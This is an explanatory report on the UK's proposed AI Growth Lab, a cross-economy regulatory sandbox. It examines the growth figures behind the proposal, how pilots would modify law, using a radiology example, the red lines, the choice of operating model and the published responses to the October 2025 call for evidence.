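# The UK AI Growth Lab: the October 2025 proposal, its design and its call for evidence

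## The October 2025 announcement and the growth case

The AI Growth Lab is a scheme that the UK government proposed on 21 October 2025 to let companies deploy artificial intelligence (AI) products that existing rules obstruct. The government would change or lift particular legal requirements for participating firms, for a limited time and under supervision. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), under Secretary of State Liz Kendall, published the proposal as a call for evidence, a paper that seeks comment on an idea before ministers settle on a design. The Lab would cover the whole economy, whereas most earlier British schemes of this type each covered only one regulator's field.

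### Sandboxes and the law around them

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited arrangement in which firms try out products under the eye of a regulator or government. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum and research body for mostly rich countries, counted about a hundred worldwide in *Regulatory Sandboxes in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). There are two kinds. In an advisory sandbox, officials explain how existing rules apply to a new product without changing them. In a rule-modifying sandbox, officials waive or change specific requirements for participants. Advice is enough for a firm whose product is lawful but hard to classify, but a firm whose product is illegal would only find out sooner that it can't go ahead.

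How hard a rule is to lift depends on who made it. Parliament passes primary legislation, or Acts, which both Houses debate and can amend. Ministers make secondary legislation under powers that an Act gives them, with lighter parliamentary scrutiny. Regulators write rulebooks and guidance for their own sectors, which rank below both kinds of legislation. A regulator can usually relax its own guidance, but neither a regulator nor a minister can suspend part of an Act for one company unless Parliament has given them the power. DSIT therefore had in mind a new Act that would let ministers create each sandbox by secondary legislation.

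According to DSIT's call for evidence, *AI Growth Lab* (2025), "most UK sandboxes are advisory". The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, opened the best-known one in 2016, and other countries later copied it. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* describes cohorts of firms trying products on real customers, with two six-month test periods a year. The Bank of England and the FCA run a Digital Securities Sandbox, where firms test distributed ledgers (shared records of transactions) in financial markets. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, has a sandbox that helped the company Yoti refine software for estimating a person's age. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock for medical AI, whose current subjects include software that listens to a consultation and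 drafts the clinical notes.

DSIT presented the Lab as the next step in this line and as a way of delivering the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which had promised to "implement pro-innovation initiatives like regulatory sandboxes". Unlike its predecessors, the Lab would involve a power to modify law.

### What Kendall announced

Kendall launched the plan at the Times Tech Summit, the same day the Chancellor presented wider regulatory reforms meant to save businesses nearly £6 billion a year by 2029. The government's press release, *New blueprint for AI regulation could speed up planning approvals*, named healthcare, professional services, transport and robotics in advanced manufacturing as the sectors for the first sandboxes. Participants would need a licence, supervisors could halt a trial, and firms that broke their terms could face fines. Kendall said the plan "isn't about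 cutting corners", and consumer protection, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property rules could not be relaxed.

DSIT wrote that much of British regulation is neutral about technology and still works. But it complained that some rules assume a person carries out an activity, while others assume that a product stays the same once it is on the market.

Radiology is DSIT's clearest example of a rule that assumes a person will do the work. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, which protect patients from needless X-rays and CT scans, define three legally accountable roles, each of which must be filled by an identifiable, registered professional. The duties include interpreting and reporting on scans. An AI system may flag an abnormality or draft a preliminary report, and a 2024 update to the Regulations allowed for such assistance.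 But because software cannot hold a professional registration, it may not report on a scan alone, however accurate it becomes. A sandbox with the power to modify rules could lift this restriction, whereas an advisory one could not.

Medical software, for example, is hard to regulate with rules made for unchanging products. Developers continually improve their models, so regulators who approve a fixed device have to decide which changes need fresh scrutiny. The AI Airlock was already working on that question with TORTUS, one of the note-taking tools, without any new power to change the law.

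DSIT's other examples make a weaker case for changing rules. Small delivery robots are subject to road and pavement laws, some dating back to 1835, but DSIT described the obstacle as the lack of a specific framework for them, and the government had already promised legislation. The press release's headline was about planning. A typical housing application is 4,000 pages long and can take 18 months to be approved, and ministers wanted 1.5 million new homes by the end of the Parliament. Yet DSIT accepted that a human must continue to make planning decisions. It suggested that AI could help with environmental impact assessments, but identified no rule that prevents officials from using it for that now.

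The government published 22 reactions to the announcement, all favourable. They came from AI companies, users of AI, investors, a law firm, industry groups and one think tank, but none came from a regulator, trade union or consumer organisation. Most were general comments about speed and red tape. Luther Lowe of the start-up investor Y Combinator wanted companies to launch "without waiting years for regulatory clarity", which an advisory sandbox can offer. Microsoft's Hugh Milward called the Lab "interesting and creative" and looked forward to hearing more.

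A few respondents described specific problems. Rafie Faruq of Genie, which sells automated legal drafting, said that AI-generated advice in areas such as housing or employment might count as unauthorised legal practice, and that Genie would use the Lab to trial an autonomous legal agent with paying businesses. Finn Stevenson of Flok Health complained that medical regulators must apply rules written for physical products to software that works differently. Stevenson also pointed out that Flok had obtained clearance for its AI physiotherapy service under those rules, so in that case the existing law had delayed the product but not blocked it.

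### The £140 billion

The largest number in the growth case is an OECD projection that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to UK growth in labour productivity, the output from a given amount of work. DSIT translated this into £55 billion to £140 billion of additional output each year by 2030. The projection comes from a working paper, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025), which combines existing estimates of how much AI improves performance at particular tasks with the share of each economy's activity that AI could affect and assumptions about how quickly firms will adopt it. The range spans three scenarios over ten years. The UK's projected gains are relatively high because finance, information technology and other knowledge-heavy services, which AI could affect most, make up so much of its economy. A policy brief drawn from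 the same work (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of only 0.2 to 0.8 points for Italy and Japan.

A footnote in the original PDF of DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) states that the monetary range "reflects DSIT analysis and assumptions and is not an official OECD estimate", and warns of considerable uncertainty about adoption and its effects. The web version gives the OECD reference but omits the warning.

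DSIT did not publish the calculation, but a rough check is possible. The table uses a round figure of £3 trillion for annual UK output and holds hours worked constant.

| Extra productivity growth per year | Extra output after one year | Extra output after five years of compounding | DSIT's figure for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | £12 billion | about £60 billion | £55 billion |
| 1.3 points | £39 billion | about £200 billion | £140 billion |

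DSIT's figures are plausible as the accumulated effect of several years' faster growth, but they are not proportional to the percentages. The upper rate is 3.25 times the lower one, while £140 billion is only about 2.5 times £55 billion. DSIT must have made some further assumption that lowers the upper figure, perhaps that adoption starts slowly. The assumption is cautious, but DSIT does not explain it.

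The government worded the claim less carefully in its press release, writing that AI could improve productivity by up to 1.3 percentage points "every year – worth the equivalent of £140 billion". Readers will naturally take this to mean that one year of such improvement is worth £140 billion, which would be true only if the British economy were more than three times its actual size.

A bigger problem is that the OECD economists modelled the spread of AI through the entire economy and did not include sandboxes, so their estimates do not measure the Lab's effect. Most of any gain will come from firms using AI in ways that are already legal. Only the part that depends on rules the Lab might modify could be credited to it, and DSIT did not estimate that part.

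Some evidence suggests that regulation matters at this scale. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund paper, uses a model of technology adoption fitted to the UK. In the model, halving regulatory constraints and expanding the supply of AI skills could together raise the output gains from AI by two thirds. But that is the joint effect of two reforms, and halving constraints everywhere is a far larger undertaking than giving selected firms temporary exemptions.

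### Who uses AI, and what holds the others back

DSIT bases its account of slow adoption on the statement that only 21% of UK businesses use AI. The figure comes from the Office for National Statistics' regular survey of businesses, reported in a bulletin of 2 October 2025. It is a share of firms, so a bakery with three staff counts as much as a bank. It does not distinguish a company that drafts its emails with a chatbot from one that has reorganised its work around AI. It also dates from autumn 2025, and figures for AI use go out of date quickly. More importantly, it does not show why the other 79% were not using AI. Some will have lacked skills or money, and some will have had no obvious use for it.

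DSIT gave regulation as the reason, citing a recent call for evidence in which 60% of responding businesses said it was a barrier to adopting AI. The footnote cites the *Technology Adoption Review 2025* by Angela McLean and Dave Smith. Firms with a regulatory grievance have more reason to respond to a call for evidence than firms without one, so the 60% describes those who replied and cannot stand for British business as a whole. Only a legal prohibition calls for a sandbox that modifies law, and the figure doesn't separate firms that met one from firms that found the rules unclear or disliked the paperwork.

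### 6.6 times more investment

DSIT wrote that companies in the Lab could expect "6.6 times more investment than without sandboxing", citing the OECD's 2023 report. The OECD did not calculate this figure but took it from Goo and Heo (2020), *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the Fintech Industry*. Goo and Heo did not calculate it either. In their review of earlier writing, they remark that financial technology (fintech) companies increased their average investment by 6.6 times after leaving the FCA's sandbox. They cite a 2019 trends report from the market-data company CB Insights for the passage.

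At that point the number only compares funding before and after. Young companies that survive tend to raise more as they grow, with or without a sandbox, so some of the increase would have happened anyway. A few large deals can also shift the average for a small group of start-ups. In the FCA's first cohort, six of the 15 start-ups later raised more than £135 million between them. The words "than without sandboxing" imply a comparison with similar firms that stayed outside the sandbox, which nobody in the chain of citations had made.

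Goo and Heo's own research compared fintech venture investment in nine countries that had introduced sandboxes with nine that had not. Total investment and average deal size grew more in the countries with sandboxes, but the number of deals did not. This is mildly encouraging, but 18 countries is a small sample, and governments may well have opened sandboxes where fintech was already growing quickly. Goo and Heo controlled for financial development and general capacity for innovation, which only partly addresses this problem.

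*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020, revised 2023), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, provides a better test by comparing firms that entered the FCA's sandbox with similar firms that did not. Entrants became about 50% more likely to raise capital, and the amount they raised rose by about 15%. A 15% increase is worth having, but it is far smaller than the 560% increase that 6.6 times would represent.

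Even the 15% may partly reflect which firms get in. By the end of 2023 the FCA had accepted 172 of 629 applications, or 27%, according to its *10 Year Anniversary* report, and it selects for genuine innovation, benefit to consumers and preparation. Matching can remove differences in age, size or sector but cannot fully remove differences in the quality of the founders or the idea. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) observe that better companies may be more likely to apply, so that applying itself signals quality to investors, and that acceptance may then serve as certification.

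If certification explains much of the effect, the Lab might reproduce it, since a government licence would also certify firms. But investors would then be responding more to the official endorsement than to any relaxation of the rules. Some of the money would move from firms without a licence to those with one, which would help participants more than the economy.

### 40% faster, and what the FCA could waive

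The claim that sandboxes speed products to market by 40% has a clearer origin, in the FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019). Innovate is the FCA's programme of support for new business models, which includes the sandbox. The regulator measured how long it took to decide applications for authorisation, which a firm needs before it can offer regulated financial services. For insurance intermediaries and payments firms in the sandbox, the average application took around 40% less time than usual.

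The FCA acknowledged that the samples were small, that the measured time excluded the weeks of help firms received before they applied, and that sandbox firms often had unusual business models, which made them a poor match for ordinary applicants. It also wrote that a causal link was very difficult to establish, because it could not know how each firm would have fared without support. The figure was then quoted without these caveats. *Deeds not words*, an FCA speech given on the day of publication, said that firms "come to market 40% faster", although the result concerned only the speed of authorisation. The OECD repeated the figure from a later academic article and credited the sandbox with supporting more than 700 firms, when the FCA had counted 686 across all of Innovate and only 110 sandbox tests, completed or under way. DSIT then applied the 40% figure to regulatory sandboxes in general.

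The saving may have come from close attention by the regulator, which seems to shorten the wait with or without a sandbox. According to the FCA's evaluation, its Asset Management Authorisation Hub, which guides investment firms through the application process but is not a sandbox, cut the average time from 199 days to 102. The FCA attributed this to the considerable effort that it and the firms had put in.

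DSIT wrote that sandboxes making "statutory modifications" can deliver exceptional economic returns, and cited the FCA's 40% figure as evidence. But the FCA's sandbox does not modify statute. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA writes its own detailed rules and can waive or adjust them for a firm that applies, but it cannot set aside the Act. Sandbox firms seeking authorisation had to meet the same basic statutory conditions as everyone else, along with the other requirements that applied to them. The FCA then added limits for the test, such as a cap on the number of customers.

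In a typical case, the insurer Laka wanted to sell bicycle cover that customers would pay for at the end of each month, according to the claims settled. The FCA told Laka informally which regulated activities were involved and gave it a restricted authorisation, and Laka capped its premiums to protect customers during the trial. The FCA later lifted the restrictions, and no law was suspended for Laka at any stage.

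DSIT's other example is a multi-agency hub in Singapore whose participants reported "significant increases" in later investment, but DSIT gives no figure or footnote for this claim. The best-documented results in the growth case therefore come from advice, attention and faster paperwork, which a government can provide without new legislation. The OECD similarly reports that sandboxes more often lead to new guidance on existing law than to amendments. It also cites an estimate that a sandbox costs its regulator about $1 million to run, whereas DSIT gave no cost for the Lab.

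None of this disproves the case for changing rules. Where the law forbids a product, such as a radiology system that reports on scans unaided, the gain from lifting the ban does not depend on how fast the FCA handles applications, and it could be much larger. Estimating that gain means working out what firms would do without each rule. DSIT referred to one such attempt, a preliminary analysis of legal services and planning, from which it concluded that removing unnecessary barriers in these and other areas could unlock "billions of pounds" by 2035. This is the only figure in the growth case that concerns the Lab's distinctive power. DSIT attributed it to internal analysis, but did not publish a range or the method, or name the rules whose removal would produce the gain.

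## How a pilot would change the rules

The October 2025 design starts with an Act of Parliament and works down to a licence for a single firm. If the trial succeeded, the rules would change permanently for everyone. DSIT was still asking for views, so it wrote most of this in the conditional, and the bill that ministers promised in 2026 could differ from it.

### From the Act to the licence

The Act would give ministers the power to create sandboxes and would set the red lines, the kinds of rule that no pilot could change. However, DSIT said only that "legislation" would specify what could and could never be modified, without saying whether this meant the Act or secondary legislation. Ministers could later change a list they had written in secondary legislation, so only red lines in the Act would reliably bind them.

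Ministers would then make secondary legislation for each sandbox. Each sandbox would focus on one kind of innovation, and DSIT suggested AI agents in professional services, AI for planning assessments and autonomous robots in advanced manufacturing. The legislation would name the rules that hold such products back and, for a limited time, either modify them or disapply them, meaning that they would not apply to specified people. DSIT did not propose a time limit and asked respondents how long a sandbox should last.

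A firm would still need a licence before it could rely on the changed rules. The licence would set safeguards, monitoring and restrictions to suit the product. *UK proposes AI Growth Lab* (2026), by the law firm RPC, lists permitted activities, risk thresholds, reporting duties and audits among the terms. This list is a sensible guess, but it goes beyond what DSIT had written.

Supervisors could end a pilot at any time if its terms were breached or an unacceptable risk emerged. The UK government's press release announced fines, but the call for evidence does not mention them, and neither document states who would impose them, how large they could be or whether a firm could appeal. The Act would have to settle these points, since a public body cannot fine anyone without legal authority.

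All rules that the instrument did not modify would stay in force, and regulators would enforce them as usual. Customers could still seek redress under consumer law, in contract or in tort, which includes negligence. A licensed firm would not face enforcement of the modified rule, but someone injured by its product could still sue.

The rules the Lab could change would also vary across the UK. DSIT proposed that the Lab cover reserved areas of regulation, which the UK Parliament keeps for itself, across the whole country. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland make their own law in devolved areas, including planning and health services, and in those areas DSIT offered only to work with the devolved governments. A planning sandbox would therefore start only in England, and a product that needed changes to both reserved and devolved rules might be legal to trial in Manchester but not in Glasgow.

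### The cliff-edge

Temporary exemptions create a problem that DSIT called a regulatory "cliff-edge". Suppose a firm's licensed product has worked well for two years. When the exemption expires, the old rule returns and the product becomes illegal again, whatever the trial found. The firm loses its customers, and investors who expect this will put in less money at the start.

DSIT was considering a power for ministers to make a tested modification permanent by secondary legislation. Participants could then carry on, and competitors who had been bound by the old rule could enter the market. Some pilots might need only new guidance or a revised code of practice.

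But the power would remove the cliff-edge only if ministers used it in time. The best evidence arrives late in a trial, and officials then have to evaluate it, consult and draft the change. Either the evaluation must begin well before the trial ends, or ministers must be able to extend the exemption, which DSIT did not discuss. Ministers might also make changes permanent too easily. By the end of a pilot, the firm and its customers depend on the exemption, so if a minister then found the evidence weak, rejecting the change would mean taking away a service people already use.

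### What Parliament would vote on

| Stage | Who decides | Parliament's part |
|---|---|---|
| Act creating the powers | Parliament | Both Houses debate, amend and vote on the text |
| Sandbox for one kind of innovation | Ministers | Accept or reject the whole instrument, or only a chance to object |
| A firm's licence | The Lab or a lead regulator | None |
| Stopping a pilot or fining a firm | Not fully specified | None |
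| New guidance or code of practice | Regulator or department | Usually none, though some codes need approval |
| Permanent change | Ministers | Accept or reject the whole instrument, or only a chance to object |

Westminster has two main procedures for secondary legislation. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must vote to approve an instrument. Under the negative procedure, it takes effect unless either House votes against it, which very rarely happens. Members normally cannot amend the text under either procedure. DSIT promised "appropriate" scrutiny but did not say which procedure it would use. It listed parliamentary scrutiny of modifications as one of several forms of oversight that respondents could tick.

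It is also undecided whether ministers could modify Acts or only secondary legislation. Lawyers call a power to change Acts by secondary legislation a Henry VIII power, after a 1539 statute that let the king legislate by proclamation. DSIT wrote of "statutory modifications" and "statutory amendments", so it probably wanted such a power. If so, MPs who voted for the Act granting it would be agreeing in advance to changes in other Acts, which they could later approve or reject but not amend.

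### Who may read a scan

DSIT got part of the law on radiology wrong when it claimed that a registered professional must fill all three accountable roles.

*The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* support this for only two of the roles. The referrer, who requests the scan, and the practitioner, who decides whether the likely benefit justifies the radiation, must both be registered professionals. But an operator is "any person" the employer entitles to carry out the practical aspects of an exposure, which include "clinical evaluation", the Regulations' term for interpreting the result. The Regulations require operators to have adequate training, but not professional registration.

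The main obstacle to software that reports on its own is that an operator must be a person. Employers may allocate practical tasks to "individuals", and each operator is responsible for the tasks they carry out and must have completed training that includes practical experience. *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* clarified the status of software by widening the definition of equipment to include anything that "directly assists an operator in carrying out a clinical evaluation". Software that helps an operator in this way is therefore equipment, but the Regulations make no provision for it to replace the operator.

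Official guidance supports the same conclusion more directly. The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* states that software may support clinical evaluation "but cannot be used autonomously", though it acknowledges that only a court could give a definitive ruling. The NHS's *Complying with the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* reserves responsibility for the task to trained human operators. DSIT was right that autonomous reporting is unlawful, but it gave the wrong reason. A sandbox instrument that waived only professional registration would lift a requirement that these Regulations do not place on operators, and autonomous reporting would still be unlawful.

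DSIT also wrote that the 2024 amendment was meant to enable assistive AI, but the amendment does not expressly permit it. In practice it brings such software under the employer's duties for equipment, so hospitals must test it before use, check its performance regularly and record which version they are running. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that 69% of radiology departments already had AI tools at the time of its 2024 census.

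### A radiology pilot, step by step

A company might, for example, have software that could report on adult chest X-rays without a human reader. For a pilot to go ahead, the Act would first have to leave the relevant parts of the radiation rules outside the red lines. Ministers would then make an instrument for diagnostic imaging that allowed approved software in licensed hospitals to carry out clinical evaluations for a fixed period.

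That instrument would need to assign the operator's duty to someone else. Breaking the Regulations can be a criminal offence, but if software did the work and nobody took on the duty, no one would be accountable under them for a careless report. The hospital is the obvious candidate. The Royal College of Radiologists' *IR(ME)R implications for clinical practice in diagnostic imaging* lists four duty holders, including the employer, which DSIT left out. As the employer, the hospital must already take steps to ensure that a clinical evaluation is recorded for almost every exposure.

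The other safeguards could stay. A registered professional would still refer the patient, a practitioner would have to justify the X-ray, and a trained operator would keep the dose as low as reasonably practicable. The MHRA would still regulate the software as a medical device, unless the instrument modified those rules too.

DSIT described licences for participating firms, but the duties in the Regulations fall on hospitals and their staff, so a licence would be of little use unless it covered the hospital as well as the developer. The terms might require that uncertain images go to a radiologist, that radiologists re-read a sample of the rest, and that the developer give notice before updating its model. The Royal College of Radiologists wants stronger evidence for more autonomous tools and an MHRA review whenever a model changes significantly. Both requirements would be easy to write into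 a licence.

If the re-read sample showed the software was missing tumours, supervisors would halt the pilot and radiologists would have to take the work back at once. A hospital that had already cut its reporting staff could not manage that. The licence would therefore have to require hospitals to keep some reporting staff in reserve, which would reduce the saving the pilot was supposed to measure.

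If an AI tool missed a patient's tumour, the patient could sue, but it is not clear whom. The Royal College of Radiologists notes there is little case law on failures of healthcare AI. Proposals range from joint liability between the manufacturer and the hospital to sole liability for the manufacturer when a tool works autonomously. DSIT has promised to leave redress unaffected, which would preserve the right to sue but leave it unclear who is liable.

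After a successful pilot, ministers would amend the Regulations permanently. They may not need a new power to do this, since the Secretary of State made the 2024 amendment mainly under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. That amendment was signed on 2 September, laid before Parliament the next day and brought into force on 1 October. Under the negative procedure, which requires no vote, an instrument is usually signed before it is laid. Preparation took longer, since the changes followed a review in 2022 and 2023, and a faster parliamentary procedure would not have shortened it.

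The Lab's main addition would be the temporary exemption, which is less essential for gathering evidence than DSIT implied. The Royal College of Radiologists considers autonomous AI neither permissible nor well evidenced at present, but says large British trials are already exploring it. A trial can compare the software's reports with radiologists' reports while doctors rely only on the radiologists' reports. An exemption would be necessary to study how a department runs once doctors stop reading the scans.

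DSIT also intended to focus on sectors without an existing sandbox. Medical AI already has one, the MHRA's AI Airlock, but the Airlock has no power to change the radiation rules. In September 2026 the MHRA published recommendations from a separate body, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The health technology outlet HTN reported that they include staged authorisation and wider use of sandboxes, so reform in this field may start before the Lab does.

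A pilot would not automatically cover the whole UK either. Health services are devolved, but a UK minister made the Regulations for all of Great Britain. Separate authorities enforce them in England, Scotland and Wales. Northern Ireland has its own version, which had not yet adopted the 2024 changes when the Royal College of Radiologists issued its guidance.

### Planning assessments and delivery robots

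The planning example fails at the second step because a sandbox instrument has to modify a rule, and DSIT named none that stands in the way. Unless respondents identified a legal barrier, an advisory sandbox would be enough to test AI on environmental impact assessments, including whether it meets DSIT's condition that public confidence in planning decisions must not suffer.

Small delivery robots would need both an exemption from existing law and new rules for their use. The 1835 law that DSIT had in mind is presumably the Highway Act, which forbids driving carriages on pavements. Because it is an Act, the Lab would need a Henry VIII power to modify it. Few rules would apply specifically to the robots once the ban was lifted, so the licence would have to limit their speed, weight and routes, and require insurance. Pedestrians would bear much of the risk. They could sue for negligence, but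 consumer law would be of little help because they would not be the firm's customers.

### Is safety a red line?

DSIT intends its red lines to include "safety provisions". Taken literally, that would rule out DSIT's own radiology example, because the rule that an operator must have proper training is a safety provision in the ordinary sense. The Regulations exist to protect patients, and the authorities enforce them as if they were health and safety regulations.

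Other examples have the same problem. A ban on vehicles on the pavement protects pedestrians. DSIT did not name the rules that obstruct autonomous robots in factories, but some of them probably keep workers out of the machines' way. In a footnote, DSIT complained that financial advisers cannot lawfully recommend an investment unless they can explain the recommendation, which limits their use of opaque AI models. But that requirement protects consumers, and consumer protection is also a red line.

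Question 15 of the call for evidence gives a different list of rules that could never be modified: human rights, consumer rights and redress, workers' protection and intellectual property. It leaves out safety. The words "such as" introduce the list, so the omission may not be significant, but respondents who read only the question would not have learned that safety rules were also meant to be protected.

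Outside lawyers were also unsure which laws the red lines protected. RPC took them to cover "health and safety" as a whole. Deniston and Bickerstaff (2025) noted in *The UK government has announced plans to introduce regulatory sandboxes* that the announcement ruled out changes to safety provisions but gave little detail on which laws the Lab would disapply. They thought data protection law might be one of them, although it could equally count as a fundamental right and so fall within the red lines.

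One way to reconcile the texts is to read "safety provisions" as consumer safety, meaning the law on dangerous goods and services. The press release's phrase "consumer protection and safety provisions" allows this, and two ministers used similar words. Kanishka Narayan listed "consumer safety provisions" in a written answer on 31 October 2025, reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave "consumer safety" as an example of a statutory red line on 10 November, in another answer on the site. The radiation rules could then fall outside the red line, since an NHS patient is not normally a consumer in the legal sense. But it would be odd if a pilot could relax protections for a patient with a suspected tumour but not for the buyer of a faulty toaster. Neither minister said this was the intention.

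A pilot could also change some rules in the Regulations and keep others. The patient has already received the radiation dose by the time anyone interprets an X-ray, so a pilot could change who reports on the image without changing the dose limits. This would make the radiology pilot less dangerous than it may sound, but reporting still affects safety because a missed cancer can be fatal.

DSIT's text as a whole is best read as saying that the level of safety must not fall, though the rules that secure it may change. DSIT wrote that the powers would operate with safeguards "protecting fundamental rights and safety", and that pilots would identify rules that ministers could update "without compromising protections". On this view, software could replace the operator if patients were at least as safe as before. That policy is defensible, but it makes safety a condition of each pilot instead of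 an item on the list of things that can never be modified. Such a condition is harder to check in advance than a list of named rules, because whether software is as safe as a radiologist is a matter of judgement and partly what the pilot would test.

On 26 March 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Earl Russell asked Lloyd to confirm that safety obligations would be among the red lines that can never be modified. Lloyd replied that there would "indeed be safeguards" and repeated DSIT's sentence about protecting fundamental rights and safety almost word for word (Parallel Parliament, 2026), but did not confirm that safety was a red line. The reply is consistent with a promise to maintain the level of safety, whereas the answers from 2025 suggest that the ban on modifications covers only consumer safety law. Either would allow a radiology pilot, but the Royal College of Nursing's position that the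 Lab should modify no healthcare regulation would not. The Act could settle the question by listing the protected provisions, or by allowing a safety rule to change only where a minister has published evidence that people would be no worse protected.

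## Who would run the Lab: the questions asked and the answers given

DSIT had not decided whether the government or the existing regulators should run the Lab. It described both arrangements in its call for evidence and asked for views in a questionnaire of 27 questions, which opened on 21 October 2025. DSIT later extended the closing date from 2 January 2026 to 7 January.

### Two operating models

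In the first model, the government would run a single Lab with one entry point for firms from every sector. Officials would set up and supervise the pilots, and sectoral regulators would help design and monitor them through an Oversight Committee. The Lab could also draw on the AI Security Institute, the government's research body for advanced AI, to learn where the technology was heading. DSIT therefore expected this model to be better at anticipating products in emerging sectors and at supporting products with uses in many sectors.

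In the second model, each sandbox would have a lead regulator, chosen for its existing remit. If a product crossed sectors, several regulators would form a consortium and one of them would operate the sandbox. DSIT thought this model would suit products in a single, heavily regulated sector, where supervision depends on specialist knowledge.

Suppose a company builds an AI agent for home buyers that recommends a mortgage and then does the conveyancing, the legal work of transferring the property. The FCA regulates mortgage advice, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors, who do much of the conveyancing, and the Information Commissioner's Office oversees the use of the buyer's data. In a government-run Lab, the company would make one application. Officials would agree the terms of the pilot with the three regulators and then supervise the pilot. In a regulator-run Lab,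 someone would first have to decide whether the FCA or the SRA should lead. Whichever led would have to supervise work outside its field, legal work for the FCA or mortgage advice for the SRA, and would depend on the other's advice.

DSIT did not say who would appoint the lead regulator or settle a dispute within a consortium. It is similarly unclear whether, under the government-run model, the Oversight Committee could stop officials from going ahead if the SRA thought the agent's legal work was unsafe.

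### The questionnaire

| Questions | Subject | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Individual or organisation; type, size and sector of organisation; contact details | Tick boxes, optional contact details |
| 6–8 | Whether the Lab would make AI easier to develop or adopt; advantages and disadvantages compared with single-regulator sandboxes | One choice, then text |
| 9–10 | Legal barriers the Lab should address; sectors or products to put first | Text |
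| 11–13 | Effects of taking part; experience of other sandboxes; lessons from them | Tick boxes, yes or no, text |
| 14–15 | Rules that pilots could modify; rules they never could | Text |
| 16–18 | Oversight of the Lab and how it would work; entry criteria | Tick boxes, with text for question 17 |
| 19–21 | Preferred operator and reason; supervision of participating firms | One choice, then text |
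| 22–23 | Whether a successful pilot justifies faster powers to make changes permanent; how to design them | One choice, then text from those who chose "yes" or "maybe" |
| 24–27 | Extending the Lab to other technologies; further comments | One choice, then text |

The online form allowed 300 words for most written answers, and respondents could reply by email instead.

For question 6, DSIT let respondents choose "much easier", "somewhat easier", no effect or "don't know". Anyone who expected the Lab to make adoption harder, perhaps because an accident in a pilot would damage public trust, had no option that matched their view. Any percentages from this question will therefore show how many respondents expected a benefit, but not how many expected harm.

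Question 11, on the effects of taking part, has a similar slant. Its three specific options are testing products that a firm could not otherwise test, becoming more competitive internationally and reaching the market sooner. A firm worried about liability or the cost of monitoring had to write that under "other". DSIT did ask about disadvantages in question 8, but only those of a cross-economy Lab compared with single-regulator sandboxes, which gave respondents more room to criticise the Lab's breadth than its power to change rules.

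DSIT also collected little information about which respondents would bear the risks. It asked only organisations for their type and sector, and its list of types had no separate entry for trade unions. The opening questions did not let individuals say that they were patients, workers or customers in an affected sector.

DSIT promised to publish a summary of all the responses and to name the organisations that sent them. The organisations that published their own responses were mostly professional bodies, regulators, researchers and campaigners. These responses are not a representative sample. A company that wants a particular rule lifted has a commercial reason to keep its plans private, so the published responses may understate the demand for exemptions. There appears to be no public response from the Information Commissioner's Office, the Trades Union Congress or the Ada Lovelace Institute,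 which researches the effects of AI on society.

### Would the Lab help?

No organisation known to have published its answer to question 6 ticked "much easier". The Royal Statistical Society (RSS, 2026) ticked "somewhat easier" but doubted that regulation was the main obstacle. It saw bigger obstacles in a shortage of technical skills, poor data systems, and the difficulty of matching an organisation's data to suitable models. The RSS thought access to experts through the Lab could help with these, but the government could provide that access without changing any law.

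As evidence that regulation matters, DSIT cited an earlier call for evidence in which 60% of businesses had called it a barrier. *Written Evidence Submitted by ACT*, from a trade association for small technology companies, added some support. It cited a survey of more than 500 firms, many of which had postponed products, removed features or waited longer for the newest AI models because they were unsure how to comply. But the survey was not confined to the UK, and ACT blamed burdens and uncertainty "rather than any single legislative provision". Clearer guidance would help every firm with uncertainty, whereas an exemption reaches only the firms in a pilot.

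ACT also ticked "somewhat easier". So did BCS, the professional body for IT workers (Penketh, 2026, *BCS' response to the AI Growth Lab consultation*). Responsible AI UK (2026), a research network, said its members were divided between "somewhat easier" and no effect.

### One Lab for every sector

Most respondents liked the idea of a scheme that covered several sectors. BCS pointed out that many AI products fall under several regulators and that small companies may not know which rules apply to them, so a common entry point would save them work. Responsible AI UK thought a cross-sector scheme would stop firms from shopping around for the regulator with the most lenient sandbox. The Professional Standards Authority (PSA), which oversees the regulators of health and care professionals, added in its *Response to Department for Science, Innovation and Technology AI Growth Lab* (2026) that regulation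 in its field is fragmented and that individual regulators may miss system-wide problems.

The RSS worried that a Lab with a wide remit would overlook hazards that specialists in each industry would notice. In the government-run model, DSIT's answer is the Oversight Committee, but that only works if the regulators on it have enough influence. BCS feared that the Lab could become so broad that it was never finished, and that queues could shut out smaller firms. ACT expected small firms to lose out if they could not afford a specialist to write their applications. DSIT had invited start-ups, large listed companies and global AI developers to apply, and did not explain how it would ration places among them.

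The consumer group Which? (2025) supported a cross-sector Lab because new products often combine data from different sectors. But it warned that each sector has its own complaints system and its own definition of a vulnerable consumer. DSIT had promised that existing routes to redress would be unaffected, which would leave those differences in place. A customer of the home-buying agent might have to work out whether the mortgage recommendation or the legal work had gone wrong before knowing where to complain.

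Responsible AI UK objected that DSIT had given no role to the people on whom firms would test their products. DSIT planned to include the public in roundtables during the call for evidence, but these would not give users a say in later pilots. Responsible AI UK wanted citizen panels to help govern the Lab, and audits led by users, who may notice harms that developers and regulators miss.

### Which laws are in the way?

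Question 9 matters most to the case for new powers, because a power to change rules is useful only if some rules are worth changing. Few of the published answers identify such rules.

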